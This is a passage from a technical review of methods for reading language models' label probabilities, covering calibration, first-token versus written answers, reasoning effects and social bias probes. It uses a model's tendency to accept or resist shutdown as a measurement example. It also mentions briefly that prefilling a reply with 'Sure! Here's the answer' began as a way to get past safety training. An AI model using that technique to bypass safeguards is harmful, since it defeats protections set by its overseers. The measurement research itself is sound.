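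Tu, Deng and colleagues reached similar conclusions with 35 models in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024). A temperature fitted on broad categories such as "bag" still helped when they tested it on narrow ones such as "backpack", but calibration depended on how similar the two label lists were. They usually needed only 40 to 50 labelled images to fit the temperature. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that temperatures fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs also improved calibration on unusual ones.

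The evidence on templates is more mixed. Tu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted with one template also worked well with others. But *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 templates at the standard temperature and found that templates with similar accuracy differed notably in calibration error. Templates that spread the labels' text vectors further apart tended to be better calibrated. These results are compatible, since one temperature can improve most templates without making them equally well calibrated. However, *Language as a Label* (2025) reports that a shared temperature helped two CLIP-type models but left SigLIP, which learned to score each image-text pair separately, comparatively miscalibrated.

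For bias probes, the more important limit is that temperature does not correct for the choice of labels. In the earlier example of two invented faces, "criminal" got 73 and 62 percent against "human being". At a temperature of 1.55, these figures become 66 and 58 percent. Adding "man" to the list at the same temperature changes them to 19 and 41 percent, so the order of the two faces still reverses.

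### After instruction tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies of words in text, and instruction tuning then changes its probabilities for other purposes. Cook and Song cite work by Kadavath and colleagues reporting that tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found a similar effect for calibration in the loose sense, with substantially worse bias towards particular labels in the tuned versions of Llama 2 than in the base versions.

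Cook and Song report more recent results, though without base versions for comparison. Their main results average nine tuned open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The models were right 72.3 percent of the time, and their sequence probabilities had a calibration error of 22.3 points. At that accuracy, assigning 100 percent probability to every answer would give an error of 27.7 points, which is only slightly worse.

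Calibration error varied widely between models. Qwen 3.5 9B had an error of only 5.3 points with the best scoring rule. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate, at 80 percent, but in one of its best configurations it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose, so its calibration error (19.0 points) was almost as high as its error rate (19.8 percent).

A right answer still had a higher probability than a wrong one in about 76 percent of comparisons. When the models stated their confidence in words, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely confident", the calibration error fell to 15.0 points, but right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones in only 64 percent of comparisons. Each test used one prompt, and different wording might change the results.

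### When no answer is correct

All these methods were shown to work on tests with an answer key. HellaSwag's key showed that dividing by a neutral probability lowered accuracy on that test, and labelled images determine CLIP's temperature. A question about a disposition, such as whether a model tends to accept a shutdown, has no answer key, so accuracy cannot be used to choose between two corrections that give opposite results.

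The choice of neutral context sets the zero point of the scale. The table applies three neutral contexts to the example of the angry customer, where "aggressive" had a probability of 0.020 and "calm" 0.010. All the numbers are invented.

| Neutral context | "Aggressive" | "Calm" | Corrected ratios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reply was" | 0.016 | 0.004 | 1.25 and 2.5 | "Calm" leads 2 to 1 |
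| "N/A. The reply was" | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.5 and 2.5 | Tie |
| "The assistant's reply was" | 0.005 | 0.010 | 4 and 1 | "Aggressive" leads 4 to 1 |

The corrected score in each row measures a different effect. The last neutral context already mentions the assistant, so the score corrected against it measures the effect of the shouting customer. The first neutral context mentions neither the customer nor the assistant, so the score corrected against it measures their combined effect. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but neither is the model's overall tendency to write "aggressive".

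That tendency may disappear completely. Let *w* be the advantage, in log-odds, that one answer has because its words are common, *d* the model's general disposition towards that answer, and *c* the effect of the particular scenario. If the disposition is equally strong in the neutral context, the correction gives

$$L_{\text{context}} - L_{\text{neutral}} = (w + d + c) - (w + d) = c$$

Contextual calibration removes the influence of word frequency, as intended, but it also removes the disposition. This is usually harmless for an exam question, where the researcher wants to know what the question contributes, but it can seriously mislead a researcher who is measuring a disposition. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 80 percent in a shutdown scenario and 90 percent when "N/A" replaces the scenario. Calibration turns the 80 percent into 31 percent, so a model that favours accepting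 shutdown in both prompts appears to favour resistance.

Zhao and colleagues assume that a content-free input should receive equal scores, which is reasonable for film reviews. There is no similar reason for a model to be evenly split between accepting and resisting a shutdown when the prompt contains no information about it. Counterbalancing does not need this assumption, because swapping the two answers reverses the effect of position without changing the preference. The nearest equivalent for word frequency is to rewrite each answer with rarer and more common words, which changes *w* but should leave *d* mostly unchanged.

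Raw probabilities are easier to justify when the researcher wants to predict the exact words a model will write. If the model writes "book" more often than "artist", the higher probability of "book" is correct. Problems arise when a single wording stands for an idea, such as "accept" for every way of agreeing to a shutdown. Sampling replies and grouping them by meaning addresses this more directly, though Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that such estimates are noisy.

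### Observed frequencies in place of truth

Calibration in the strict sense requires something to compare probabilities with. For a disposition, the natural choice is how often the model does the thing in question. Thelwall and Yang (2025) made a simple comparison of this kind in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each of 96,800 journal articles five times, from one to four stars, and compared the token probabilities of the possible ratings with the ratings the model gave the same article in other runs.

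The match was close but not exact. Even identical requests with identical answers could produce different probabilities. For one article, the probability of four stars was 18 percent in some runs and 8 percent in others. When Thelwall and Yang instead asked the model to state a percentage for each rating, the match was poor. In one large group of fields, more than half of its replies gave the same four percentages (10, 20, 40 and 30). For articles with that forecast, the model gave three stars over 90 percent of the time, not the 40 percent it had forecast.

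This supports reading the model's probabilities directly rather than asking the model to state them, but the close match is not surprising, since each rating is sampled from such probabilities. The match also has little to do with whether the ratings are right. A model that always gives the same wrong answer, with a probability of 100 percent, is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of its own ratings even though it is badly calibrated as a judge of articles. So the overconfidence that Cook and Song measured is not, by itself, a reason to distrust a probability as a forecast of the model's next answer to the same prompt.

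A more demanding test compares the probe with behaviour in another format. The researcher could collect the scenarios in which the probe gives "accept" about 80 percent, put an agent in each, and count how often it complies. If it complies in half of them, the probe overstates compliance, but its scores may still be useful after rescaling. Thelwall and Yang took this view of the model's ratings, which they judged by rank correlation with experts' average scores for university departments because the model used a narrower range of the scale than the experts did.

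Observed behaviour can also settle how much to correct for a neutral context. With data on many pairs of answers, the researcher can fit

$$\text{log-odds of behaviour} = \alpha + \beta\,L_{\text{context}} - \gamma\,L_{\text{neutral}}$$

Raw scores predict behaviour best if γ is near zero, and fully corrected scores predict it best if γ is close to β. Estimating γ requires more than one pair of answers, because a single pair has the same neutral log-odds in every scenario and their effect cannot be separated from α. A researcher can compare several neutral contexts in the same way and keep the one that predicts best on held-out scenarios.

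Values fitted on shutdown scenarios may not work for other dispositions, such as honesty, so they need to be checked again for each one. CLIP's temperature transfers well between label lists, but it only rescales the scores, whereas the weight on the neutral context can change which answer ranks first.

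## Comparisons with the model's written answer to the same question

The simplest behaviour to compare with a label probability is the model's written answer. The researcher keeps the question and options the same, lets the model reply in text, and checks whether the reply picks the option whose label had the highest probability. If it doesn't, the label probability is unlikely to predict what the model does in situations that resemble the question less.

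### Letters and replies in early chat models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, made this comparison with six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. They took 414 questions about public issues from Pew surveys and asked each one ten times, changing the order of the options each time. For every question they noted the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They then had the model write its reply, always choosing the most probable next token, so that sampling noise could not make the reply disagree with the letter.

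Simple text matching correctly identified the chosen option in only 55 percent of replies. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a version of Mistral 7B on some of them. This classifier was 99 percent accurate on replies not used in training, so its mistakes explain very little of the results below.

The option letter with the highest probability often differed from the option the model chose in its written answer. In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell with size, from 66.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Mistral models generally had lower rates.

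One cause of these mismatches is that chat models often begin with a preamble such as "Sure". The answer letters then have little probability at that position, and their ranking there may be unrelated to the letter that comes later. Refusals are another cause. Llama 2 7B declined to answer as many as 51.4 percent of the questions. Wang and colleagues counted the letter of the survey's "Refused" option, but a model that refuses in its own words does not start with that letter. Many mismatches remained even without the refusals.

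The prompt can also distort the first token. When one version included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token choice of Llama 2 70B was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the sample ended in "A/B/C" instead, both the first-token choices and the written answers moved towards A and B, so the prompt can distort written answers too.

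Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the MMLU exam, where the answers can be marked:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy from written answers | Accuracy from first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
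| Mixtral | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The differences in accuracy are much smaller than the mismatch rates. Llama 2 7B gave two different answers to half of the questions, but its two accuracy scores are only 6 points apart because many of the disagreements cancel out or are between two wrong answers. Similar accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods agree on individual questions.

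### Which reading is more stable?

When the first token and the written answer disagree, one reason to prefer the written answer is that written answers changed less when Wang and colleagues reordered the options. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 if the model picks the same answer in every order. With the loosest instructions, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for first tokens. Some of that consistency may be due to refusals, since a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. But Llama 2 70B refused less than 10 percent of the time, and its written answers were also more stable than its first tokens (0.43 against 0.62). Mixtral was the only model for which first tokens were more stable.

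*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by much the same team, added typing errors and swapped words, and found that the advantage of written answers grows with the mismatch rate. Gemma 7B had the highest mismatch rate, 56.8 percent. When the options changed places, its written answers had an entropy of 0.56 and an MMLU accuracy of 50.8 percent, compared with 0.87 and 30.2 percent for its first tokens. Mistral 7B, with a mismatch rate of 10.2 percent, showed hardly any difference between the two methods. Part of Gemma's gap arose because it usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter, so its first token was not the answer. Reading the probabilities one or two tokens later helped slightly, but written answers remained more stable. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50 percent, written answers also showed less bias than first-token scores that were statistically corrected for letter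 preference.

Neither study tested sequence probabilities, meaning the probability of a complete answer such as "A. Strongly agree". Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) did in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, and they reached a different conclusion. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared sequence probabilities, first-token probabilities and ten sampled written answers per prompt, while varying the prompt style, the order of the letters and the type of label. Sequence probabilities changed least on average. Written answers were not consistently more stable than first-token probabilities, although they were less affected by order and labels in the Llama and Qwen families.

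Some of this stability comes from the formula. Shen and colleagues scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Once a model has written "A", the words "Strongly agree" are almost certain, because it only has to copy them from the list. Suppose two answers have four tokens each, their letters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and all later tokens have a probability close to 1. The scores are then

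$$0.9^{1/4} \approx 0.97, \qquad 0.1^{1/4} \approx 0.56$$

which rescale to 63 and 37 percent. If reordering the options swaps the letter probabilities, the first answer falls from 90 to 10 percent by the first-token method but only from 63 to 37 percent by the other. The favourite changes in both cases, but the second distribution appears to move much less.

Shen and colleagues measured stability in two ways, and only one is open to this objection. When the prompt style changed, the distance between distributions was lower for complete answers in every model. The most probable answer, which flattening does not affect, changed less often for complete answers in the three oldest families, Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. So scoring complete answers had a real advantage in some models, but it was less general than the distances suggest.

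Shen and colleagues also warn against treating stability as the goal, because a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but provide no information. They therefore tested whether the value scores predicted how the model rated actions in related scenarios. In one scenario, for a question on the importance of family, a spouse proposed that elderly parents move in, and the model rated how much it favoured agreeing or finding a care home. The correlation between value scores and action ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, whichever method produced the scores. Written answers did best in two Qwen models, with correlations of about 0.4. Rating an action is also a form of self-report, so the correlation between value scores and actual conduct could be even weaker.

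### Prefilled answers

Models newer than Llama 2 and its contemporaries still open their replies with something other than the answer, and they can use the same opening almost every time. On mathematical word problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to start with a less likely token did not reduce the share of correct solutions nearly as much as it reduced the opening token's probability. A very high first-token probability can therefore provide little information about the answer.

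Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's reply so that the next token is more likely to be an option letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. The prefix also removes an ambiguity in English, where a reply that starts with "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C". For Llama 3.1 8B, an option letter was the most probable next token on 9.5 percent of MMLU questions without the prefix and 99.3 percent with it. The increase was smaller for Phi-4, from 10.7 to 41.2 percent.

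Accuracy improved too, though by very different amounts. When only the letters counted, Llama 3.1 8B went from 63.1 to 68.4 percent on MMLU, so its letters were already in a fairly good order at a position where it would almost never have written one. Gemma 2 9B went from 33.9 to 72.1 percent. On three other exams, prefilled scores were about as accurate as freely written answers. (As the Llama 2 results show, this does not mean that they agreed question by question.)

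The results for surveys are less encouraging. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models play respondents in American and German political surveys, and checked whether a model gave the same answer when the options had letters or not, and when their order was reversed. Their measure of agreement, Fleiss's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The figures are for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters:

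| Method | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, with only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| Option written into a fixed template | 0.74 |
| Free reply, sorted into options afterwards | 0.76 |

With the fixed template, the model could write only one of the listed options, so its choice still came from token probabilities over a closed list, yet that choice was nearly as stable as a free reply. This suggests that the low figures have more to do with where and how a program reads the probabilities than with the probabilities themselves. Ahnert and colleagues were simulating people, so their study does not show which method best reflects the model's own tendencies.

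When used to measure dispositions, prefilling can also hide refusals. The technique began as a way to attack safety training, because a reply that already starts with "Sure! Here's the answer" may continue with material the model would otherwise withhold. Preventing refusals does no harm on an exam, but a refusal may be the model's usual reply to the shutdown question.

### One label at a time

The comparison changes when more than one label can apply, as when a tweet is both angry and sad. Probabilities of 70 percent for "anger" and 25 percent for "sadness" might seem to show how strongly the tweet expresses each emotion. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by having Llama 3 models write all the labels that applied and recording the label probabilities just before the model wrote each one.

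In larger and more heavily tuned models, the top label usually had a probability close to 1, even when the model went on to write other labels. On a set of tweets with 11 possible emotions, the second most probable label was not the next one written in 48.1 to 69.2 percent of cases, depending on the model, and when it was not next, it usually never appeared. Its probability also only weakly predicted whether the model would add another label or stop.

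The first set of probabilities therefore describes which label the model will write first. If an agent can accept a shutdown and also save its work or warn a colleague, it may still warn a colleague even when that label has a low probability.

### Before and after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the researcher two places to read a probability. Let *x* be the question, *y* an answer and *r* a piece of reasoning. The probability that the model ends up with *y* is an average over everything it might write on the way:

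$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

A probability read before any reasoning measures what the model would answer if it had to respond at once, while one read afterwards is $P(y \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write.

Suppose that a model reasons about a shutdown before it answers. In 70 percent of runs the reasoning leads towards "accept", which then gets a probability of 0.99, and in the other 30 percent it leads towards "resist", and "accept" gets 0.01. The model accepts in 69.6 percent of runs overall, but a reading taken after the reasoning in any single run gives either 99 or 1 percent. A reading taken without reasoning could give 40 percent and still be correct, because it measures the model in a different situation.

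The researcher can average the final probabilities over many runs, but this removes one of the main advantages of probing. With 20 runs, counting the answers estimates the acceptance rate with a standard error of 0.103. Averaging the final probabilities reduces the error only to 0.100, because nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning.

Experiments confirm that reasoning raises the final probability whether or not the answer is right. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave MMLU to seven models, including GPT-4o, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the increase was larger for wrong answers. Better answers cannot explain all of this, because calibration error also rose in all seven models on questions where the model chose the same option both ways, from 6 to 21 points for Llama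 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. After one round of reasoning and answering, the probability of giving the same answer again was close to 1, although the models were no more accurate. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), however, when asked to think again, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo often changed answers that had a probability of around 0.9.

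Reasoning can also change the conclusion of a values survey. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and measured the squared difference between their average answers and those of Americans. For scale, this difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Reasoning reduced a Mistral model's difference from Americans from 0.041 to 0.022 when the model sampled its answers, but increased it from 0.094 to 0.188 when the model always took the most probable token. All four figures come from written answers, so written answers don't provide a single standard for checking a probability. The comparison should use the settings in which people will use the model.

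### Access to the probabilities

Outside researchers cannot make the comparison for many leading commercial models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the developer also required a structured answer. Where OpenAI's interface does provide probabilities, it lists them only for the 20 most likely tokens, as Ahnert and colleagues note, so the probability of an unlikely option may be missing.

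*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers now work around this. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on everyday decisions, such as whether a message is a phishing attempt. They asked the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write a probability for each option. Users cannot switch off reasoning in three of these seven models or in the open GPT-OSS models. For the GPT-OSS models, Chen and colleagues read the label probabilities at the start of the final answer, after the reasoning.

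A model's stated probability is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It wrote A in all 200 calls, even though it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent when asked to describe the distribution.

Some companies now sell option probabilities as a product. OpenAI's Decisions API, for example, returns them from GPT-6 Luna without generating text. Chen and colleagues found that the API was less accurate than the ordinary version of GPT-6 Luna (68.6 against 71.2 percent) and less successful at long tasks, but better calibrated. Anyone who wanted to use the API's probabilities to describe the chat model would first need to compare them with that model's replies.

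### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between the label probabilities and the written answer is the strongest evidence when the model was free to write something else. A one-letter answer, like the star ratings of journal articles, is bound to match the probabilities it is drawn from. In Wang and colleagues' study, stricter instructions reduced the mismatch rate for five of the six models, partly because they left the models less freedom to answer differently. If the most probable letter still matches the written answer when the model may explain itself or refuse, researchers have good grounds to replace written answers with label probabilities, which take less compute, for that model and that kind of question.

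The comparison should also allow for variation in the model's written answers. If a model answers "accept" 60 percent of the time and the probe correctly assigns "accept" a probability of 60 percent, the probe's top label will still differ from 40 percent of sampled replies. Comparing the probability with the share of "accept" replies avoids this problem.

Even perfect agreement can come from a bias that affects both readings. A model that always prefers option A will show that preference in both the letter probabilities and the written reply. Jang and colleagues' results suggest a subtler problem, which is that both readings can be concentrated on one option. They had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as people with various backgrounds, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57 percent of combinations, all 50 answers were the same. In their tests with requested distributions,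 the token probabilities were similarly concentrated.

Label probabilities and written replies can agree almost perfectly even when the model's certainty is specific to one version of the prompt, so their agreement doesn't establish a strong tendency. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording from call to call, the answers varied too, and their distribution moved closer to that of real survey respondents. A researcher who finds a probability of 99 percent for "accept" and 50 acceptances in 50 written replies should therefore repeat both measurements with the options reversed and the question reworded. If the prompt insists on a choice, both measurements will still miss a preferred answer that is not on the list.

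## Social bias scores compared with behaviour in use

Even when a model's label probabilities match its written answers, both are responses to the same question. A harder test is whether the probabilities predict the model's behaviour in a different task, and much of the evidence on this comes from research on social bias. For example, a model might give "he" a much higher probability than "she" in sentences about engineers. An employer who uses the model to sort job applications needs to know whether it will pass over qualified women, which the probability alone doesn't show.

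Researchers call a bias measure intrinsic if they take it from the model itself, and extrinsic if they take it from the model's output in a task. They disagree about where label probabilities belong. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) counts the probabilities of stereotyped sentences as intrinsic. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reserves "intrinsic" for measures of a model's internal representations and lists probabilities under "extrinsic prediction". For an employer using a model to sort job applications, this classification matters less than how closely the measurement resembles that task.

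### Word vectors and the programs built on them

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of measure in hundreds of models. It used word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity, as CLIP does, but between words. For example, it takes each male or female word's average similarity to career words and subtracts its average similarity to family words. The score is the difference between the male and female results, divided by a standard deviation.

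They then used the vectors in programs that worked out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and in programs that detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The extrinsic measure was the gap in precision or recall between groups. There is a recall gap, for example, if a program catches a smaller share of the hateful tweets aimed at women than of those aimed at men. To get a range of scores, they strengthened or weakened the stereotypes in the vectors, by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, and retested the programs each time.

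No relationship between WEAT and performance gaps held across tasks and languages. The best result was a moderate positive correlation for pronouns with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap for embeddings altered by moving the finished vectors and negatively for those altered by editing the training text, so the two correlations cancelled out. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

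Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the pronoun task to do best because its test sentences and WEAT both use common career words. Moving "she" closer to "farmer" directly helps the program link the two. A tweet that insults women may contain no career words, so there is no obvious reason the same change should help the program recognise it.

### Training between the score and the task

Kaneko and colleagues tested three bias scores that, unlike WEAT, use probabilities. They tested them on BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in missing words. Each score compares two sentences that differ only in a few words, such as "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and the same sentence about Mary. The StereoSet score uses the probability of the words that differ, given the rest. The CrowS-Pairs score uses the probability of the shared words, given the ones that differ, so that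 a common name like John has no advantage. AULA uses the probability of every word, given the whole sentence, and weights each word by the attention it receives. For all three, the model's bias is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, minus 50.

They tested 28 models, made up of seven originals and three versions of each that they had treated to reduce bias. They trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on three tasks and measured the gender bias in the results. The tasks were predicting someone's occupation from a biography, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the sentence scores before fine-tuning and the bias in each task afterwards.

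| Task | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biography | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Only the correlations of 0.53 and 0.30 were statistically significant. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.53 means the two measures agree on which model is more biased in about three-quarters of pairs. For occupations, the task closest to the employer's, the sentence scores were no better than guessing. The 28 models are also weaker evidence than 28 independent models would be, because each original shares most of its training with its three treated versions.

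Fine-tuning may explain the poor match. All three treatments lowered the sentence scores, but bias in the occupation and implication tasks tended to rise. Kaneko and colleagues followed two of the models through fine-tuning and found that bias in the tasks grew during training in both the treated and original versions. The training data for the implication task contained about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones, so the models had plenty of opportunity to relearn an imbalance. Jin and colleagues had argued earlier that treated models keep the benefit through fine-tuning, but according to Kaneko and colleagues, that study covered only one model and two datasets.

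If this explanation is right, the scores could have been accurate when measured but out of date by the time of the task. The table only partly supports this. Sentence similarity has by far the smallest training set (5,700 examples) and the highest correlation, but implication has the largest training set (393,000) and still has a higher correlation than occupations. Measuring the sentence scores again after fine-tuning raised the correlation in only three of the nine cells.

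Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, report a better match for some scores. They tested five models on the same biography task and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in predicted occupations, while the CrowS-Pairs score correlated less. They recommend using the variant alongside other measures and tests on real tasks. But with five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and testing many scores on so few models will probably produce a high correlation by chance.

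### Changing only the texts

These studies differ in models, scores and tasks all at once, so it is hard to tell what makes a score predictive. An experiment by Orgad and Belinkov isolates the effect of the dataset used to compute the score, keeping the models, type of measurement and criterion the same. They took models trained to predict occupations from biographies, with several kinds of treatment to reduce bias, and measured how easily a person's gender could be recovered from the models' internal representations. This measure correlated well with bias in the predictions when it was computed on the biographies (r² = 0.567, or a correlation of about 0.75), but r² fell to 0.025 when it was computed on WinoBias, a set of short sentences about occupations and pronouns.

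Although this measurement is not a label probability, label probabilities are probably no less sensitive to the text around them, because they change a lot with a template's wording. It makes more sense for the employer to run the probe on real applications than on sentences like "The engineer is a woman".

The measure of behaviour that a bias score is compared with can also depend on the test set. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the gap in precision between women and men with the share of women in each occupation. Precision for nurses, for example, is the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses, and it depends on how many female and male nurses the test set contains. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test biographies, but −0.80 or −0.89 on test sets with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, depending on how the set was balanced. The share of actual nurses that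 the model recognises does not depend on the numbers of female and male nurses in the same way, and the corresponding correlation barely changed (0.78 and 0.75). A bias score that failed to predict the precision gap on one test set might therefore predict it on another, even if the model were the same.

### Bedtime stories and personas

People now mostly use language models without fine-tuning them for a task, so the explanation that the model changed between testing and use no longer applies. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard bias tests predict behaviour better in this setting. It used seven models already tuned to follow instructions: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

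The standard tests were label probability probes. One gave the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and compared the probabilities of "physician" and "secretary" as the referent of "he". Another gave the model only an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and added up the next-word probabilities of eleven male words and, separately, eleven female words.

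For comparison, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, short descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and paragraphs for people learning English. Lum and colleagues covered 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 texts for each, and classified every text as male or female by its pronouns. They then applied the same formulas to the probes and the texts. If $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are the male and female shares for occupation *o*, and there are *n* occupations, two of the formulas are

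$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f), \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

A model that writes every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman can have a skew of zero, because the two biases cancel out, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. A third measure, stereotype, is the extent to which the model's choices match the actual majority gender in each occupation.

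Of the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version looked least biased on all three measures in the standard tests. In the written texts, it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and task. A model chosen at random would be least biased in three on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

Sampling error explains little of this. With 40 occupations and 30 texts for each, the standard error of the skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, if nearly all the texts contain gendered pronouns. But picking the best of three models is a coarse test and can fail when their scores are close. The standard tests also had weaknesses. Hardly any English sentence continues "accountant is" with "his" or "boys", so the total probability of the candidate words must be small, and rescaling hides that. The physician sentence tests pronoun comprehension,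 whereas the stories show which gender the model uses when the prompt leaves it open.

Lum and colleagues point out that counting the next word over many completions of "accountant is" would eventually give the same figures as reading the probabilities, so sampling would not have improved the probes. The problem is the situation they test, since finishing a two-word fragment has little in common with telling a child a story.

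The models' bias rankings also differed among the three writing tasks. If the model that writes the least biased stories does not write the least biased user descriptions, no single score can rank the models correctly for both tasks. This is evidence against a single general gender bias that a better probe would reveal, though each task used only one prompt, so some of the difference may come from the prompts' wording.

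Developers have since replaced these models, and the size of the mismatch may differ in current ones. The mismatch is not limited to old models or to bias, since the probe in *AgentHabit* also predicted agents' behaviour poorly.

### Dialect, jobs and verdicts

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their version, matched guise probing, places a tweet in African American English or Standard American English inside a prompt such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be' and measures the probability the model gives to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

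In half of the experiment, the two texts have the same meaning, for example "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". For an adjective *x*, the comparison within a pair can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English})}{P(x \mid \text{Standard American English})}$$

Comparing a word's probability across the two dialects cancels the advantage of common words, as dividing by a neutral context does. Dividing by a neutral context could also remove the disposition, but this comparison keeps it because the disposition being measured is the difference between the dialects.

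Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with about 2,000 texts in each dialect and several prompts. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Texts with more features of the dialect produced stronger associations, and further tests indicated that the models were not just reacting to dialects in general or to departures from standard English. These results are much stronger evidence of an association between dialect and negative adjectives than most single-template tests provide.

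The researchers also tested the models' decisions. When the models matched speakers with occupations, the jobs they most associated with African American English, such as cook, soldier and guard, tended to have less prestige than those they least associated with it, such as professor and economist. The association explained 19 percent of the variation in prestige. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with Standard American English.

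Hofmann and colleagues measured these decisions in the same way as the adjective scores, by comparing the probabilities of a short list of outcomes after the same two sets of texts. The decisions are therefore not an independent criterion for those scores. T5 had to be left out of the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks "acquitted" and "convicted" as single tokens. No model wrote a judgment or an assessment of an applicant.

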